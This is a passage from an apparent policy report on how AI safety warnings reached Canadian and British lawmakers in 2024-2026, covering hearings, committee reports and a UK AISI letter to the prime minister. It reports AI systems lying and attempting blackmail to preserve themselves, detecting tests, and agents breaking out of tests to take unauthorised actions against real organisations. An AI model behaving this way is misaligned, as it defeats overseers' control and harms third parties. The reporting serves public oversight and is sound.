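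Champagne sent the committee the text of his proposed amendments in November 2023. They listed seven kinds of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, health care, policing and online content moderation. They also added duties for developers of general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which the original bill had not mentioned.

The institute researchers' testimony cannot have produced these changes, because they testified about two months later. Bengio may have influenced the duties on general-purpose systems through the advisory council, but there is no public record of it. In February 2024 he was still asking for a computing threshold, a national security category and duties that began during training, so the amendments evidently had not met his requests on catastrophic risk.

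Tessari L'Allié called the amendments "a good step in the right direction". Ashley Casovan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought Parliament was moving "way too slowly" but was pleased that the amendments responded to what the government had heard. Both comments suggest that consultation had some effect, though neither shows whose advice the minister took.

The committee began reviewing Bill C-27 clause by clause in April 2024. It started with the privacy provisions and never reached AIDA. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025, and the bill lapsed before MPs could vote on any of the researchers' proposals.

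### Extinction and chatbots at the ethics committee

After the 2025 election, several committees began their own studies of AI. The House of Commons ethics committee studied the challenges posed by AI and its regulation, and heard more about human extinction than the industry committee had two years earlier.

Tessari L'Allié testified again on 26 January 2026, telling the House of Commons ethics committee (2026) that smarter-than-human AI was the biggest threat to Canadians' safety. He emphasized domestic law less than he had before. He wanted Canada to lead international talks and prepare a treaty that the United States and China might sign once a crisis left them no alternative.

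The MPs repeatedly asked about present harms. Michael Barrett, a Conservative, asked about chatbots that had encouraged suicide and about sexual images of children, and suggested that Parliament might have to deal with those first. Michael Cooper, also a Conservative, asked about teenagers and AI companions, and Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal, asked about dependence on foreign technology. Only Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois asked at length about loss of control. He asked whether building defences against ever more powerful systems was a losing strategy, and Tessari L'Allié agreed that in the long run it was.

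The MPs had good reason to ask about chatbots, since people had already died. Parliament also has more power over chatbots used in Canada than over model training abroad. It can require a company to protect children who use its chatbot in Canada, but it cannot stop an American lab from training a model in Texas.

A week later David Krueger, a machine learning professor, gave the starkest warning from anyone with a post at a Canadian institute. The House of Commons ethics committee's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* lists him as an individual from the Université de Montréal, but he introduced himself as a professor there and at Mila. He thought superintelligent AI, meaning systems much smarter than people at everything, was about five years away if nobody acted. He said Canada and every other country should make slowing or pausing its development their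 top foreign policy priority.

Krueger argued against relying on tests because existing ones could show that a system was dangerous but not that it was safe. He also said that nobody knew how to give a system exactly the goals its designers intended, and that a small error might lead a superintelligent system to take resources that people needed to survive. He suggested controlling the specialised chips that advanced AI requires, because very few companies can make them.

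If Krueger is right about tests, the safety institutes can warn a government to stop a release but can never give it good grounds to approve one. Many researchers would consider this too strong, since engineers in other fields use several kinds of evidence together to argue that a system is safe. The claim is still a useful caution for a legislator who hears that an institute has tested a model and found no problems.

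He also told MPs that for most of his career the risk of extinction had been taboo, and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers. This is one person's recollection, and he had an interest in explaining why others had not spoken up sooner. But if he was right, the pressure came from other scientists, so even an institute with fully independent funding could have failed to tell legislators about the danger.

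The other witnesses in that hour were Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that had donated to Bengio's organisation LawZero. Both wanted superintelligence banned until it had public support and scientists could show that it was controllable. Tegmark complained that Canada had "less regulation on AI than on sandwiches". He proposed that AI companies, like drug companies, should have to test a product before selling it, to show that it would not drive children to suicide or help terrorists make biological weapons. The proposal was shrewd because it gave MPs who cared mainly about chatbots a reason to support a law that would also cover catastrophic risk.

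### Scientists and executives at the Senate

Within a month, the Senate's social affairs committee heard from both scientists speaking for themselves and executives speaking for institutes, so its hearings offer the clearest comparison between the two.

Geoffrey Hinton, Vector's co-founder, appeared as an individual before the Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology (2026) on 26 February 2026. He spent about two of his ten minutes on the risks of AI and the rest using LEGO blocks to explain how language models understand words. He warned that people might use AI to create "terrible new viruses" and that nobody knew whether humans could stay in control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He wanted governments to fund research on that problem, which he thought at most 1% of AI researchers were working on, and to require companies to test chatbots thoroughly and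 publish the results.

Bengio followed on 12 March, also as an individual, though the chair of the Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology introduced him by his posts at LawZero and Mila and his CIFAR chair. He said that AI systems had lied and attempted blackmail in experiments to preserve themselves, and that the most advanced models now seemed to detect when they were being tested. He argued that Canada could not build safe frontier AI alone and should work with other middle powers on both the science and a treaty.

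Eleven days later he asked MPs for something more modest. According to the House of Commons industry committee's *Evidence of meeting #29 for Industry and Technology*, he wanted companies to disclose how they managed risks and to show that their systems would not cause harms scientists could anticipate. He pointed to laws in California, New York and the European Union as models. He also called it a "myth" that regulation had made Europe fall behind in AI, and blamed investors' fear of risk instead.

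On 25 March Glenda Crisp, Vector's chief executive, told the Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology that Canada was good at AI research but slow to use the technology, mainly because Canadians did not trust it. She complained that the government's C$2 billion programme for computing infrastructure was two years behind schedule. Stephanie Enders, Amii's chief delivery officer, told the senators the same day about Amii's work in research, education, business adoption and start-ups.

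Senator Katherine Hay, who had met Crisp and Hinton, said the two famous scientists had made AI seem "a little frightening" and asked how Canada should balance that fear with the need to lead. Crisp called the concerns legitimate and said all three institutes had safety researchers, but she thought the "bigger risk for Canada at this point" was being left behind, according to the Senate of Canada's transcript. Enders mentioned the institutes' work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute and Amii's methods for discussing risk with companies.

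Senator Marilou McPhedran then asked what would happen to the country if the assumption that the risks were manageable proved wrong. Crisp said human oversight was necessary and that there would be major risks if people took their hands off the steering wheel. Enders talked about who was responsible for data, outputs and governance. Neither addressed Hinton's and Bengio's worry that people might lose control of AI even while trying to oversee it.

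This fits what the institutes' funders pay for. Crisp said Vector's mission was to help organisations adopt AI research faster, and described its sponsorship programme as the world's second largest after MIT's. CIFAR and the three institutes had asked for similar things in private, in a July 2025 grant proposal that was mostly about talent and companies. The senators may also have invited the executives to talk about adoption because they had already heard from scientists about danger.

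The witnesses' jobs probably explain the difference better than whether they spoke for an institute or as individuals. Bengio was Mila's scientific director and could speak from his own research, whereas Crisp ran an organisation with more than 300 partners. Formal capacity does not fully explain the difference, because Bengio raised the gravest risks while speaking for Mila in 2024, and Papernot spoke as an individual without emphasising them.

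### What the senators recommended

The Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology published an interim report, *Fuelled by Technology, Powered by Humanity*, on 18 June 2026. The committee had held six meetings, heard 29 witnesses and received 28 written submissions. At least six of the witnesses worked for CIFAR or had a post at one of the three institutes. Unusually, the committee used endnotes to match its findings to witnesses' testimony, which makes their influence easier to trace.

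The committee took up the executives' request for computing power, recommending that the government keep investing in Canadian computing capacity and help people and businesses adopt AI. The endnote to this recommendation documents the institutes' influence. It quotes Crisp's remark that it would be "really great" if the government spent the money it had promised, and also quotes Strome and Enders. The institutes were not solely responsible, since Coveo, a Canadian software company, had made a similar case for adoption.

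The committee wrote in its findings that many experts, including inventors of important AI technologies, had told it that AI approaching superintelligence was an existential threat. It cited Hinton, Tessari L'Allié, the AI Futures Project (an American forecasting group) and an executive from Bell. It also prominently featured Hinton's warning about viruses and loss of control in the chapter on regulation.

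None of the seven recommendations mentions that threat. The committee listed emergency planning for superintelligence as a subject for future study, alongside data sovereignty, beneficial uses of AI and the labour market, which already had its own recommendation.

Hinton also warned senators that AI could replace so many workers that governments would lose their tax base. The Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology's web page for *Fuelled by Technology, Powered by Humanity* (2026) shows that the committee repeated this concern, led its news release with it, and recommended preparing the labour market. The committee also called for research on the future of work and on inclusive AI, but not for research on controlling advanced systems, which Hinton had specifically asked governments to fund.

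The senators had evidently listened to Hinton. In the news release, the deputy chair, Sharon Burey, wrote that humanity would probably face "complex existential threats" if superhuman AI emerged. The likelier explanation for their response is that they already had programmes and departments for unemployment, while Hinton had told them that nobody knew how to solve the control problem. Funding research would still have been an easy first step.

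The committee called for an urgent, comprehensive law that would require strict tests before release and be enforced by an independent regulator. This recommendation doesn't mention catastrophic risk, but it could reduce it. AIDA had included neither an independent regulator nor the early safety tests that Bengio wanted. Whether the tests would help prevent a catastrophe depends on what they cover, and the committee singled out chatbots in its discussion.

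### The federal strategy and the unfinished studies

The government had published its new national strategy, *AI for All*, two weeks earlier, so the interim report cannot have influenced it. The senators welcomed the strategy's emphasis on Canadian values, its promise of AI jobs, its choice of priority industries and its commitment to work with other countries on safe AI. Only the last has much to do with catastrophic risk. Prime Minister Mark Carney made a more concrete promise that month, to let the Canadian AI Safety Institute evaluate more models. This could give legislators evidence of their own if the institute publishes its results.

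The government acted faster on present harms. On 10 June it introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would restrict social media for children under 16, require chatbot services to prevent access to harmful content and create a Digital Safety Commission. Public anger had grown after a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, by a person whom an AI company had not reported to the authorities. The senators supported the bill's general approach but noted that it was not a comprehensive AI law.

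In April, The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026) described a witness urging a Senate committee to support a ban on superintelligence. That month the ethics committee's chair complained that competing priorities and parliamentary manoeuvring were delaying its work on AI, according to The Wire Report's *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee* (2026). The industry committee questioned Evan Solomon, the AI minister, on 15 June and held its last AI hearing the next day. Giuliani (2026), writing for the disarmament group Mines Action Canada, expected that committee's report in the autumn. The Senate committee has until 31 December 2026 to deliver its final report, and could still make a recommendation based on the scientists' warnings about superintelligence.

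## How UK AISI's warnings reached Parliament in 2026

UK AISI's staff have tested unreleased models that few professors see, but they work for the British government, and ministers have a say in what they tell Parliament. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, by contrast, told Canadian senators that people might lose control of AI without needing anyone's permission. In 2026 a committee of MPs waited about three months to question AISI's director. The prime minister later read MPs a warning from the same director, one day after receiving it.

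### What a civil servant may tell a committee

The government's guidance for civil servants who give evidence to select committees is known as the Osmotherly Rules, after the official who wrote the 1980 version. The rules are based on the principle that ministers answer to Parliament for what their departments do, so officials give evidence on behalf of ministers and under their direction.

In practice, the minister chooses which official attends. If a committee asks for someone by name, the minister should normally agree but has the final decision. Officials should give facts and explain government policy, but not say whether they think the policy is right or reveal what advice ministers received. The House of Commons has never formally accepted the rules, and its committees have a general power to summon witnesses. But a summoned official must still follow the minister's instructions, and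 so may be unable to answer some of the committee's questions.

If a UK AISI tester watched an AI agent break into a real company's computers during a test, the tester could tell a committee what the agent did and how often. If an MP asked whether the government should have let the developer sell the model, the tester could only explain the government's position. The tester would have to decline to say whether the institute had privately urged ministers to seek new legal powers.

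University professors don't face these restrictions. In April 2026, Professors Neil Lawrence and Dame Wendy Hall gave evidence to the Business and Trade Committee's inquiry *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Either could have told the MPs that ministers were making a serious mistake. But professors rarely get to test a model before its release, so they have usually seen less of the evidence than witnesses who can't speak as freely.

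Without the rules, an unelected official could campaign against an elected minister, and ministers might stop asking for frank advice if a committee could demand to hear it. The rules also leave UK AISI free to publish research, including some that embarrasses the labs. But MPs lose the chance to ask the researchers what they think the government should do about their findings.

### The July request

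Liam Byrne's Business and Trade Committee questioned three ministers on 8 July, as it was finishing its inquiry into AI and the workforce. According to the committee's transcript, Byrne asked Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, how Britain could depend less on the United States, which had recently delayed British access to some advanced models. Narayan talked about buying enough chips from NVIDIA, finding other suppliers and eventually designing more chips in Britain. His answer was a coherent account of industrial policy, but it did not address the delayed models, which mattered a good deal to UK AISI.

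That month the committee also asked to meet the institute. On 7 September Byrne wrote to its director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that the institute had not confirmed the meeting in almost two months. In the letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), he called the meeting central to the evidence the committee needed to finish its inquiry. The institute had finally replied that week but proposed a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" and asked for an answer by 15 September. He sent a copy to Narayan.

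The delay may have had an innocent explanation. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Andy Burnham became prime minister in the week of 23 July. He then broke up the department that housed UK AISI, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, and de Zoete became director only in August. A request could easily have got lost. The committee also mainly scrutinised the business department, which did not run the institute before or after the move. Byrne did not accuse any minister of blocking the meeting, and there is no evidence that one did. Still, he had to write a public letter to get a better date, which shows how little a committee can do when an institute is slow to reply.

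On the day Byrne complained, Narayan described the institute's work to the House of Commons in a written statement. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) reported UK AISI's finding that the length of hacking tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were well ahead of that trend. Narayan also told MPs about the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended, and acknowledged that one had happened at UK AISI itself.

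Peter Kyle had promised updates like this when he renamed the institute in February 2025. He told a committee chair that he would keep both Houses informed of its work, and that some risks might come "from the models themselves". Narayan's statement was fuller than many ministerial accounts of AI, and he acknowledged the institute's own mistake. But because the statement was written, an MP who wanted to know how confident the testers were in the five-month figure would have had to send him a written question and wait for a reply.

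### The hearing of 13 October

By 22 September the committee had a new name, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, and had invited UK AISI, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists some possible questions. One was whether companies should decide for themselves if a model was powerful enough to need independent tests, or whether the law should require tests before release. Another was whether the companies would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including "evidence that human control may be failing". The committee was evidently interested in loss of control before it heard from the institute.

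Three panels were due to appear on 13 October, according to the witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026):

- **Former insiders:** Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI; Aengus Lynch, an AI researcher; and Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of UK AISI
- **Companies:** Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman of Meta
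- **Government:** Henry de Zoete of UK AISI; Cat Little, the most senior civil servant at the Cabinet Office; and Alexandra Jones, a senior official at the business department

Kokotajlo told the MPs that companies were building ever more powerful models without knowing how to control them, and that their tolerance of risk was "catastrophically high". *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) reports that he said he had felt pressure at OpenAI to "mince my words a bit" in public, and that the company had stopped some internal research and forecasts from coming out. Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology dangerous. The MPs also heard that an Anthropic employee had considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity, but they had no way to check this second-hand figure.

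This was useful evidence about how the labs behave, though some of it was old. Adler had left OpenAI in late 2024 and acknowledged that its culture might have changed since. Neither he nor Kokotajlo had direct experience of how OpenAI had tested its 2026 models.

Irving, who sat on that panel, was UK AISI's former chief scientist and had co-founded an organisation called Resolution. Former officials must still keep secrets, but Irving no longer spoke for a minister, so he could tell MPs what he thought of the government's policy. The committee heard from him and the institute's current director, who could not freely disagree with the government, on separate panels two hours apart.

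The committee put the former insiders' evidence to the companies straight afterwards and asked how they worked with UK AISI. Three of the four company witnesses had jobs in policy, and Booth-Smith had been Rishi Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street. People in such jobs can say which laws their employers would accept but are less likely to know why a particular model misbehaved. Byrne, quoted in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), summed up their evidence as "disarray among the tech giants" over what the rules should be. Eight days earlier, the same four companies had been unable to tell New York's city council how large the risk of losing control was, according to Gioino (2026) in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*.

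Byrne summarised the last panel by saying that senior officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". The Osmotherly Rules allowed the officials to tell MPs this because it was a fact, even though it was awkward for the government. The rules would not have allowed De Zoete to add that ministers ought to have decided by then, which would have been hard to say anyway with the Cabinet Office's most senior civil servant beside him.

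The next day the committee announced a long-term inquiry into AI safety. It planned separate calls for evidence on specific questions instead of one general call, and said it would return to questions that ministers and companies had left unanswered. This approach suits AI safety because a company's answer can be out of date in three months.

### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the inquiry's first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. In it, MPs from three parties praised UK AISI's "invaluable work" but pointed out that it depended on voluntary cooperation. Companies did not have to give the institute new models before release or tell it about incidents. If the institute and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe, nothing obliged the company to act.

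The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's rules. The table pairs each gap with the closest evidence public by then, though the committee may have relied on other evidence.

| Gap | Closest public evidence |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk | Kokotajlo's account of the industry's tolerance of risk |
| No legal power to obtain access to models | UK AISI's loss of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 in September |
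| No independent check on safety claims | Anthropic and UK AISI's disagreement over why newer models behaved better |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside companies | AI agents that broke out of tests in the summer |
| No duty to provide evidence of safety before release | The voluntary basis of UK AISI's tests |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Companies' own decisions to disclose the summer's incidents |
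| No power to restrict or stop a model's use | Officials' admission that ministers had not decided how to act |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Powerful Chinese models that anyone can download |
| Weak liability and redress | Unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during UK AISI's test |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Kokotajlo's account of research that OpenAI held back |

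Most of these gaps concern catastrophic risk as well as present harms. The fourth may matter most for loss of control, because a lab can use a model in its own research for months before releasing it. A test just before release would come too late to catch a problem that began inside the company.

The footnotes to the opening chapter give some idea of whom the committee listened to. The committee cited the April hearing with Lawrence and Hall for its hope that Britain could sell AI testing and assurance services abroad. It cited a speech that Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, gave on 13 October, the day of the October hearing, for the danger that hostile groups might use AI to develop biological weapons. Its central claim, that the most advanced AI was developing faster than people's ability to manage the risks, cited witnesses' answers to questions numbered 23 or lower, so the answers probably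 came from early witnesses and not from de Zoete, who was on the last panel.

If so, the committee's main warning rested on witnesses who were free to give their own opinions. UK AISI's published research may still have shaped their evidence, especially Irving's. But the committee seems to have used the institute mainly as an example of what Britain was doing well and of how much it depended on the companies' goodwill.

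The committee recommended laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It left the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. This division of labour was sensible because UK AISI can estimate how likely a model is to help an attacker but has no special authority to decide how much danger the public should tolerate.

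### The letter of 29 November

Eleven days later, de Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter. Their claim was more serious than any the institute was previously known to have made to a prime minister in a public document, and they were careful to say how unsure they were.

They began with the labs' use of AI to build their next models. They wrote that there was evidence this was speeding up development, but that how far it would go was "highly uncertain". They didn't know whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. An AI system would design a better successor, which would then design a better one still, and each generation might take less time than the last.

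The letter's claim about the present had support from outside government. On 5 November METR, the American evaluation group, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research had probably caused most of the speed-up. But people still run that research, so the faster pace does not show that AI could do it without them.

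De Zoete and Burnikell also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is a weaker claim than saying the techniques will fail. A method that stops today's models from helping with a cyberattack might also work on much stronger ones, but nobody has shown that it will.

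The two directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI might outpace people's efforts to supervise and control it, and that this could do significant harm. If AI shortens the time between models, testers have less time to examine each one, and researchers have less time to fix safety techniques before they need them for the next model. The outcome depends on whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else, which nobody knows yet.

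The institute was more cautious here than the committee had been. The MPs had stated as fact that AI was advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks, while de Zoete and Burnikell described something that could happen. The MPs' claim was also broader, since the risks of AI include fraud and cyberattacks as well as loss of control. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that UK AISI exaggerates dangers to win money or attention, because an institute that wanted to frighten ministers would probably have mentioned its uncertainty less often.

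### Burnham before the Liaison Committee

On Monday 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs that regularly questions the prime minister. Byrne, one of the chairs, asked him how the government would defend the country against AI-enabled attacks and against AI systems that were advancing faster than people could make them safe.

Burnham replied that he had received the institute's letter the day before and would publish it that afternoon. The transcript that Byrne posted, Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, shows that he read out the passages on recursive self-improvement and on losing the ability to control AI. Both passages included the phrase "highly uncertain". He then told the chairs that people had to stay in control of the technology and set out four principles:

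- People should be able to make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the labs.
- AI should serve the public good, and bad actors should not get hold of it.

Burnham also gave his own view that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Reuters report in The Straits Times attributed those words to the institute's letter, but in Byrne's transcript they are Burnham's comment between two quotations. This small mistake presented a politician's impression as a finding by government scientists. A reader who saw only that sentence would think UK AISI was more certain than it was, although the report quoted the institute's doubts further down.

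The government's announcement was stronger still. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He expressed less of the uncertainty outside the committee room, but he had read the institute's caveats aloud, and anyone could check the letter by the end of the afternoon. By contrast, when Kyle sent Bengio's expert report to a committee chair in January 2025, his covering letter left out the dangers.

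The select committee chairs had to question Burnham without having read the letter he was quoting. He told them he would give them the rest later. The government's website published the announcement at 3.14 p.m. and the letter ten minutes later. That evening Burnham also sent the Liaison Committee a two-page letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026). MPs who wanted to test the evidence behind the warning would have to do so at another meeting.

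### Who controlled the timing

Byrne's committee asked to meet UK AISI in July and questioned its director in October. Burnham received a letter from the institute on a Sunday and used it in Parliament the next day. The difference arose mainly because the institute works for the government. Under the Osmotherly Rules, advice to a prime minister normally stays confidential. Burnham could release the letter because the advice was for him, but de Zoete could not have decided on his own to read it to Byrne's committee.

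He also chose a good moment. Reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks were rising, an attack had recently taken Department for Work and Pensions services offline, and Britain was about to take over the G20 presidency. Burnham told the chairs that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. The announcement was ready that afternoon and included plans for a cabinet committee on AI and an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. The letter arrived just before all this, so it was probably written with publication in mind. Downing Street may have asked for it, though nobody has said so.

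None of that makes the letter's contents less credible, since they were consistent with the results on dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards that UK AISI had been publishing for well over a year. The concern is that a prime minister could withhold warnings he or she doesn't want to publish. If de Zoete and Burnikell had sent the same letter to a government that was about to announce a deal with one of the labs, ministers could have kept it private, and a select committee might never have known to ask for it.

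The comparison makes the government's route look a little better than it was, because a letter takes less organising than a hearing with eleven witnesses, and the committee's wait included a summer recess and a change of prime minister. But in October MPs could question the institute's director in public and compare his answers with those of the companies and his former chief scientist, whereas on 30 November they could question only the prime minister, Burnham, who had not done the tests.

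### What MPs had heard already

The letter may have made little difference, because AI agents and whistleblowers had already brought loss of control to MPs' attention. There is a lot of evidence for this.

In December 2025 an MP submitted a written question about AI systems that might escape human control. Narayan answered on 17 December that many experts took the possibility seriously and that it "warrants close attention". The same day, the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from Roman Yampolskiy for its inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). Yampolskiy is an American professor known for arguing that nobody will be able to control superintelligent AI. In a Commons debate that month, an MP thanked PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, for its help, according to Westminster Brief. In a June 2026 debate reproduced by Parallel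 Parliament (2026), a member of the House of Lords listed the Pope, the head of MI5 and Anthropic's founders among the people calling for action on AI.

On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science, innovation and technology committee, wrote to Narayan about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the letter, published by UK Parliament, she asked what companies had to report about such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. That month Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he thought there was a greater than 10% chance that AI would threaten humanity's survival within ten years. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* describes how Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about a report that Anthropic had kept its latest model from UK AISI. Burnham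 acknowledged "risks to national security".

Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI could kill people on a huge scale, was also invited to give evidence to Parliament in September, according to *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (Koopman, 2026). He was not on the witness list for 13 October, but he testified in New York the week before. The House of Commons Library, which provides impartial briefings for MPs, published *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) the day before the hearing. The briefing introduced the possible harms and explained that experts disagreed about what the risks were and how likely they were.

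MPs were already interested in loss of control when de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham, so the letter cannot explain how that interest began. Byrne's committee had asked companies about it in September and had published its ten gaps before the letter. Burnham had also promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. On 30 November he credited his conversations with the labs and other leaders as well as the institute, and said that even people in the labs had come to think that "intervention is needed". He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier.

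But UK AISI had contributed to some of the earlier warnings too. It had discovered and published one of the summer's most serious incidents, and Narayan used its measurements in his statement to the House. Its former chief scientist sat on the panel of insiders. MPs who became worried about AI because of that summer's news may have been reacting partly to the institute's work without knowing it.

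The letter most likely affected what the prime minister felt able to say. A warning from Kokotajlo or Hubinger is one person's opinion, and a prime minister who repeated it would invite an argument about that person. A letter from the directors of the government's own institute is easier to quote, especially when they admit what they don't know. The letter probably affected the timing and tone of Burnham's statement more than his decision to make AI a priority.

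It had less visible effect on the law. Byrne told Burnham that the four principles echoed much of his committee's report, and they do overlap on incident reporting and independent checks. The overlap is weak evidence that the committee influenced Burnham, because researchers had proposed both ideas for years. The committee had asked for legal powers over the companies, whereas Burnham wanted an international agreement and asked companies to be open in the meantime. The only bill in his announcement dealt with cyber security.

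Byrne pressed Burnham on whether the labs would really go along with the new principles. He pointed out that Anthropic had just redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence, apparently METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Burnham said he had been talking to the labs directly.

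## Which risks get through and which are filtered out

UK AISI's directors could warn the prime minister about loss of control in November 2026 partly because that risk was within their remit. Ministers had excluded bias in AI systems from the remit when they renamed the institute in February 2025, so its testers had no official reason to look for it. The effect of a remit is easy to miss because when nobody runs a test, there is no suppressed report to find.

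### The British and American remits

The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the institute's new name on 14 February 2025 and listed biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime among its concerns. It said that a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

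The press release did not mention AI systems escaping human control. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) included that risk in a written statement to Parliament, citing Bengio's report and saying the country must not ignore it. Loss of control therefore remained part of the institute's remit, but someone who read only the press release could have thought the institute dealt only with crime and defence.

Bias was in the institute's remit before February 2025 and out of it afterwards, though it may never have been a large part of the work. The government chose bias as one of the subjects for the institute's early tests in 2023, and the researchers presented an example of it at Bletchley Park. Kyle was therefore not quite right to say that the institute's work "won't change", or to tell Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on".

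A reasonable case for the change was that university researchers can test a model for bias without security clearance, whereas few people outside government can judge whether its advice would help someone build a weapon. In his letter to Chi Onwurah, however, Kyle argued that the change matched "public expectations", and cited no evidence of what the public expected. The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group, was worried instead about the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. It saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence, where the models' own security flaws could be dangerous.

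The American change went further. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (3 June 2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". He said US CAISI would be the industry's main contact in government, test models under voluntary agreements and look for backdoors in rival countries' AI systems. It would also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

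| Risk | UK AISI, February 2025 | US CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Included | Included |
| Cyberattacks | Included | Included |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Included | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Included in the statement to Parliament | Not mentioned |
| Backdoors in rival countries' systems | Not mentioned, though it tests models from any country | Included |
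| Bias | Excluded | Not mentioned |

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed in Washington. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. Testing did continue, as MacKenzie expected, including a joint assessment of Kimi K3 a year later. But US CAISI's duty to resist foreign regulation supports Carvao's reading. A British or Canadian committee that takes evidence from CAISI should know that one of CAISI's tasks is to argue against some of the laws the committee might propose.

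Lutnick's department also told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". This keeps testers away from speculation, but it could exclude dangers that people hope to prevent before anyone can demonstrate them. Loss of control might still qualify, because in summer 2026 AI agents took unauthorised action against real organisations during tests. Such incidents are much easier to demonstrate than hypothetical risks from superintelligence.

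### Where else Parliament can hear about bias

Kyle told Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, through a funding competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and its work on AI assurance, which helps organisations check that their systems are safe and responsible. He did not name a body that would test the leading models for bias and report to Parliament.

Testing matters more for bias than for most present harms because the people affected often cannot detect bias themselves. A fraud victim knows that the money has gone, but a woman whom a hiring system ranks too low sees only a rejection. To find the pattern, someone has to run many similar applications through the system. Ministers removed bias from the remit but kept fraud, which victims can report themselves.

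A Commons debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 shows the result. The Labour MP Sarah Russell said that she and other women were getting less attention on LinkedIn than before, and that some had seen it recover after changing their listed gender to male. She cautioned that she had not been able to speak to LinkedIn (Hansard, 2025). Kanishka Narayan, the minister, replied that equality law protected people from discrimination by AI. Russell, an equality lawyer, said she knew of no British cases on this kind of bias. Narayan offered to look at any gaps in the law but said that nobody had pointed one out to him.

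Neither Russell nor Narayan had a test result to cite. If Russell had asked about biological weapons, Narayan could have described UK AISI's work, as he did later in the same speech.

Some harms outside the remit have better routes to lawmakers. Two speakers in that debate cited the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity that campaigns on children's safety online, and one described its evidence that chatbots had given children dangerous advice. The Joint Committee on Human Rights was holding an inquiry into AI and could take evidence on discrimination. Canada's safety institute had made bias against speakers of minority dialects one of its first long-term projects. But a charity usually starts with a harm that families have noticed, and a committee depends on others to do the testing.

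### The Turing Institute and language models

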